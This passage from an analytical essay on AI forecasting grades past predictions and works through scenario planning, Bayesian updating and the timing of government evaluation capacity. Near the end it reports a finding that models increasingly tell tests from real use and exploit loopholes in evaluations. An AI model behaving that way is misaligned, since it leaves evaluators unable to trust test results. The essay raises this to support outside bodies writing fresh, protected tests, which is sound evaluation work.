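In the comments under *A Bear Case*, one commenter guessed that developers would double the average length of their training problems every six months and that models would learn to handle longer work. Ruthenis predicted that this would somehow fail once the work became too long and complicated. METR's 50% time horizon then rose from one hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours in September 2026, whereas doubling every six months would have raised it to only nine hours. The limit Ruthenis expected hasn't appeared on METR's tasks, but they are tidier than the work he had in mind, so he could still be right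 about messy projects.

Several commenters gave his overall picture a 60% to 80% chance of being right. One objected that a model would nearly have to be AGI to pass his proposed tests. If so, the tests might provide no evidence against his view until AGI had nearly arrived. Some of his other predictions were also hard to disprove, such as "meaningless benchmark jumps", which fits almost any rise in scores.

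Forecasts of sudden success have failed too. *2025 in AI predictions* grades several of them. It judges Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 to be mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but none did.

### Why the record is hard to read

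The errors of 7 to 10 points are a poor measure of how wrong the forecasters were about coding ability, because the benchmark was flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only 84%, below the forecasts of 85% and 88%. Some models had also seen problems from the benchmark in training, which could raise their scores without any improvement in coding ability.

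How a forecast scores also depends on when it is graded. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In spring 2026 it put AI revenue well behind the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year, with OpenAI at roughly $25 billion and Anthropic at just under $20 billion. By August, press reports put the two companies' combined annual revenue rate above $100 billion.

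Even a large number of graded predictions may provide little independent evidence. The arrival of reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, science and programming at once, so a forecaster could be right or wrong on ten benchmarks just because they did or didn't expect it. People are also more likely to collect and grade bold predictions than dull ones, so lists of famous failures are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

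Forecasts that give probabilities for specific tasks are easier to check, but one year of results from a few of them can't separate a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names two tasks in each of five areas, from mathematics to video games, and gives AI about an 80% chance of managing one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the other. If those probabilities were exactly right and the areas were independent, AI would still manage three or fewer of the five easier tasks about a quarter of the time.

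In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative by comparing the compute needed for training with estimates based on the human brain. Scott Alexander's retrospective, quoted in the comments under the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that she was close on companies' spending and the price of compute but underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, training becomes about 4 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

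Her figure came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Researchers had already found most of the easy savings on that task, but many remained at the frontier. She had said she was least sure of this part of the forecast. Forecasters had long records of spending and chip prices to extrapolate from, but algorithmic efficiency had been measured mostly on old problems, and frontier methods were about to change.

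## Planning for several scenarios at once

A government or company that has to act before forecasts improve can prepare for several paths for AI progress, decide beforehand what evidence would favour each, and look for actions that make sense on more than one.

### Scenarios that already exist

The most detailed scenarios come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts, asked a larger group of experts for comments, and used trend lines to make each scenario concrete. For software tasks, they started from GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, then varied the pace.

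| Scenario | Assumed pace | 50% horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

These are 24-hour days (the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes), so "24 days" means 576 hours, or more than 14 working weeks.

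The scenarios' figures were soon out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the stalled scenario's time horizon in November 2025, before the paper came out. Even the accelerating curve implied a horizon of only about 10 hours for September 2026, or perhaps 16 on METR's newer task suite, while the reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours. The accelerating scenario also requires human-level social skills, creativity and learning on the job, so the longer horizon doesn't mean that scenario has arrived. But if progress stalled today, software agents would still have a time horizon about ten times as long as the one in the OECD's stalled scenario. Planners who use these scenarios should therefore keep their assumptions about pace and recalculate the horizons from current data.

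Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios because they think the uncertainty is too great. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something between slowing and continued progress by 2030, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

The International AI Safety Report uses the same four scenarios and likewise gives no probability for any of them. It does cite a pilot survey about one kind of acceleration, in which AI makes as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The agreement between the Safety Report and the OECD paper is not independent evidence, because the Safety Report's writers contributed to the OECD paper and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, was one of the nine experts interviewed for it.

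The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues covers surveys, prediction markets, compute models and trend extrapolation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. The review sorts experts into three groups: those who expect scaling to be enough for AGI, those who think it will take new methods, and those who doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly. Sarma and colleagues don't endorse any forecast. They largely assume that investment and improvement will continue at some rate and don't develop a stagnation scenario, so a planner who relied on the review alone would have no detailed declining scenario.

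Some scenario sets are mainly for testing policies. The UK's Government Office for Science and AI Security Institute worked together on *AI Scenarios 2030*. Its five scenarios range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). *AI Scenarios 2030* warns that the future may combine elements of all five. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, also describe five scenarios. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, which involves listing the main uncertainties and the forms each could take, then building scenarios from combinations that fit together.

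A set of scenarios without probabilities can help a government find the weak points in a policy, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend on fixing them.

### A procedure with probabilities

A planner can add what these sets leave out in six steps:

1. Choose a measure of progress and a date that matter for the decision.
2. State what would cause each scenario.
3. Give each scenario a probability.
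4. Write down what should be observable in each one, and by when.
5. Update the probabilities as evidence arrives.
6. Choose actions in light of the probabilities, and review them when the probabilities change.

This example projects the best ECI score to September 2029. The score starts at 167 in September 2026 (published values for GPT-6 Astra range from 166 to 169). It gains 14 points in the first year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate. The yearly gain then halves, stays the same or grows by 40%, depending on the scenario.

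| | Declining | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| September 2027 | 181 | 181 | 181 |
| September 2028 | 188 | 195 | 200.6 |
| September 2029 | 191.5 | 209 | 228 |
| Illustrative probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The probability-weighted mean for 2029 is about 208, almost the same as the linear path. A planner who reported only the mean would seem confident of steady progress, even though the scenarios are more than 36 points apart and the linear one has only a 50% chance. It would be more useful to report a 70% chance of a score above 200 and a 20% chance of one above 220.

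Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so 36 points correspond to a difference of about 150-fold in task length. By the same rule, even the declining path would take the horizon from 40 hours to about 1,200, or 30 working weeks. Although the rule applies to well-defined tasks and nobody has tested it anywhere near that far, planners shouldn't assume that the declining path is harmless.

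With a starting rate of 18 points a year, the linear path would reach 221 instead of 209. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 already represented half of the first year's gain, though Epoch AI's refit probably accounts for part of that increase.

### Causes and probabilities

In the earlier calculation with Ho and colleagues' model, capability still grew at about half its old pace when training compute stopped growing but efficiency gains continued. A fall in the yearly gain from 14 points to 7 therefore requires compute growth to stop almost completely, and a further fall to 3.5 requires algorithmic progress to weaken too. A milder decline, in which each year's gain is three-quarters of the last, would reach about 199 in 2029. That path better suits a planner who expects compute growth to slow but not collapse.

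Progress could be linear because inputs keep growing at their current rates, or because AI-assisted research makes up for slower growth in compute. We couldn't tell which from ECI scores alone.

On the exponential path, the yearly gain nearly doubles between the first year and the third. AI-assisted research could cause this if the feedback loop were strong enough to sustain itself. But if the 1.9-fold speed-up in ECI growth that METR measured at Anthropic spread to the whole frontier, the yearly gain would also rise from 14 points to about 27, then stay at that level. Both cases would show a gain of about 27 points in the year to September 2029, but they would be very different by 2032.

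The probabilities are illustrative but have some basis. The linear scenario gets the most weight because simple extrapolations of the ECI trend have been fairly accurate over a year or so. The survey estimates of 8% and 20% are for a threefold pace over two years, which is faster than the exponential path here, and the forecasters gave them before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. A 20% probability for a weaker acceleration therefore doesn't seem too high.

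### Signposts and what can imitate them

All three paths reach an ECI score of 181 in September 2027, so the first year of scores wouldn't help a planner tell them apart. The paths separate in the second year, but six months into it the highest and lowest scores are still only about 6 points apart. To tell the paths apart sooner, a planner would have to track what causes progress to follow one path or another.

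| Scenario | Early sign, by September 2027 | ECI gain in the following year | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | Companies cancel record-sized data centres, and training compute less than doubles in a year | Under 10 points | A pause in training or a shelved release |
| Linear | Training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, and AI speeds up research by about as much as in 2026 | 10 to 17 points | A changed test or a refit that hides a change of pace |
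| Exponential | Independent assessors find that AI speeds up research at least threefold | Over 17 points | A larger inference budget |

A planner can rule out a pause like those of 2026 by checking when companies stopped and restarted training. A changed test is a serious problem because the boundaries between the scenarios are only about 3 points from the predicted gains, and Epoch AI's refit in late 2026 moved one model's score by about that much. Planners can avoid this problem by comparing old and new models on the same version of the index. If the gain came from developers spending more on each answer, it should shrink when evaluators rerun the tests at a fixed cost per task.

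Whether a signpost has appeared can also depend on how it is worded. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make planners reconsider long timelines, one of which is AI completing multiweek software projects on its own. If that means 80-hour projects at a 50% success rate, the time horizon would have to double from 40 hours, which at the reported pace would happen around January 2027. If it means an 80% success rate, the horizon would have to grow from about 4 hours to 80, which at the same pace would take until about January 2028.

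The other event is AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. In Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. By these figures, AI has already passed the threshold if "substantially" includes collaborating, but is well below it if AI has to lead the research. A usable signpost has to specify the measure, the success rate and who does the measuring.

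### One update, worked through

METR's figures imply that AI accounted for a factor of about 1.7 in the 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. Suppose a planner decides in advance to look for an independent finding, by September 2027, that AI speeds up research at a leading company at least threefold. The planner gives such a finding a 10% chance in the declining scenario, 25% in the linear one and 70% in the exponential one.

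Under Bayes' rule, a scenario's new probability is its old probability times the chance of the finding in that scenario, divided by the sum of these products for all three scenarios. For the exponential scenario, the product is 20% times 70%, or 14%. The three products sum to 29.5%, so the new probability is 14/29.5, or 47%.

| Scenario | Before | Chance of the finding | After the finding | After no finding |
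|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 30% | 10% | 10% | 38% |
| Linear | 50% | 25% | 42% | 53% |
| Exponential | 20% | 70% | 47% | 9% |

The mean forecast for 2029 rises from 208 to 216 if assessors report the speed-up and falls to 204 if they don't. Planners easily forget to make the downward revision, because news outlets rarely report the absence of a finding.

Suppose the company had also bought far more compute for its research agents, which could have produced much of the speed-up in any scenario. The planner might then put the chance of the finding at 20% in the declining scenario, 40% in the linear one and 70% in the exponential one. The probability of the exponential scenario would rise only to 35%, and that of the linear scenario would stay at 50%.

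Counting the same evidence twice has the opposite effect. If two news reports described the same assessment and the planner updated on each, the probability of the exponential scenario would reach 74%.

Some published forecasts already link a signpost to a probability. In the survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, the 8% estimate rose to 18% when respondents assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. By Bayes' rule, such AI is about 2.5 times as likely in futures with the compressed progress as in futures without it. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, particularly ones that show how an action would change the outcome. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a policy would make it more or less likely.

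### When to build evaluation capacity

A government that wants to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities itself, instead of relying on developers' results, could plan for several scenarios in three ways. It could make a robust choice that does acceptably in every scenario. It could make a flexible choice, taking a cheap first step that leaves several options open. Or it could make a triggered commitment, promising to act when a signpost appears.

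In this example, the government wants full capacity by the time the ECI reaches 195. The ECI reaches 195 around June 2028 on the exponential path and in September 2028 on the linear one. On the declining path, if the yearly gain keeps halving, the ECI never reaches 195, because the gains add up to just under 28 points.

The costs and lead times in this example are invented. A full institute costs 100 units and takes 18 months to build, so if work starts at the end of 2026, it is ready just in time for the exponential path. A core team costs 30 units, and expanding it later takes nine months and costs another 80. If capacity comes too late, society loses 200 units on the linear path and 1,000 on the exponential one.

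| Choice | Declining | Linear | Exponential | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Build a core, expand if needed | 30 | 110 | 110 | 86 |
| Wait until the ECI paths separate | 0 | 300 | 1,100 | 370 |

Building everything now is robust because it costs the same in every scenario. Starting with a core team is more flexible and looks cheaper on average in the table, but that average depends on the government recognising the declining scenario in time to avoid the cost of expanding. To be ready for the exponential path, the government has to start expanding by September 2027, when all three paths are still at 181. If the early signs were useless and the government always expanded, starting with the core team would cost 110. This option is cheaper than building everything now only if the government would correctly hold back in more than about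 40% of declining cases, without wrongly holding back in the others.

The deadline also affects how to set the trigger. In September 2027 the government can spend 80 units to expand, or wait and risk the harm from expanding too late. Even if it has ruled out the exponential scenario, waiting is cheaper only when the declining scenario is more than about 70% likely. The government should therefore commit to expanding on that date unless strong evidence of a decline appears, whereas the usual trigger leads to action only after a warning.

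The research speed-up wouldn't change this decision. The probability of decline is 10% if assessors find it and 38% if they don't, both well below 70%. Raising the probability from 30% to 70% would take evidence more than five times as likely in the declining scenario as in the others. A government in this position would find cancelled data centres and slowing compute growth more useful as evidence than another report of rapid progress.

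The example leaves out some practical reasons to prefer a core team. Bengio and colleagues warn that early action can entrench measures that don't work, and a large institute built around today's tests might need rebuilding once models score near the maximum on them. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Experienced staff and secure access to models should stay useful for longer than any one set of tests. Sarma and colleagues recommend funding organisations outside the developers to keep writing new tests and to keep a protected set that no model has seen. They name the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the bodies already doing some of this work.

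The same review suggests that support for workers can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear, while spending on innovation should continue whatever planners believe about timelines. Waiting for a trigger makes sense when a government can respond faster than the harm grows, but it makes much less sense for evaluation, which takes time to build and is most useful before a model's release.

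### Objections

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of scenarios leaves out mixed paths, such as rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. In the ECI example, gains of 14, 19.6 and 0 would match the exponential path until September 2028 and then finish below the linear one. A planner can add such a path, but there will always be others, so it helps to tie decisions to thresholds instead of scenario names. This mixed path and the exponential one both reach 195 in June 2028, so the government needs its evaluators by the same date in either case. The plateau matters more for decisions that depend on the level in 2029, such as how large the institute should eventually be.

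Critics can also say that the numbers are made up. The OECD paper calls its own 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary". The accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster. The probabilities in the ECI example are no better supported.

The best reply to doubts about the probabilities is to vary them and see whether the decision changes. In the evaluation example, even with the exponential scenario ruled out, waiting costs less than building everything now only if the declining scenario is more than two-thirds likely. The choice between building the full institute and building only the core first is much closer, and depends on how good the early evidence will be. The government can therefore be fairly confident that it should start, but less confident about how much to build at first. A government that waits without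 stating probabilities is still acting as if decline were very likely.

Triggers can also come too late for political reasons. By the time officials agree that a signpost has appeared and a parliament has approved the money, the nine months may have passed. Legislators can approve the funds and legal powers in advance, to take effect on the chosen date. Officials also need to check the signposts often. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities could appear in the late 2020s.

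Preparation may matter most in the fastest scenario, even if that scenario is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues compare such preparation to defence planning, where governments prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The cost table supports their argument. The exponential scenario has a 20% chance but accounts for 220 of the 370 units in the expected cost of waiting. If the declining and exponential scenarios were the only possibilities, a 9% chance of the exponential one would be enough to justify building everything now.

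Planners should count only the harm that preparation would prevent. Otherwise this argument could justify almost any expense, because they can always imagine a worse disaster. The RAND review acknowledges that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations it discusses would not be ready in time. If the ECI reached 195 in December 2027, the full institute would open six months late, but a core team could already be testing models. The fastest scenario therefore gives more reason to start quickly than to build something large.
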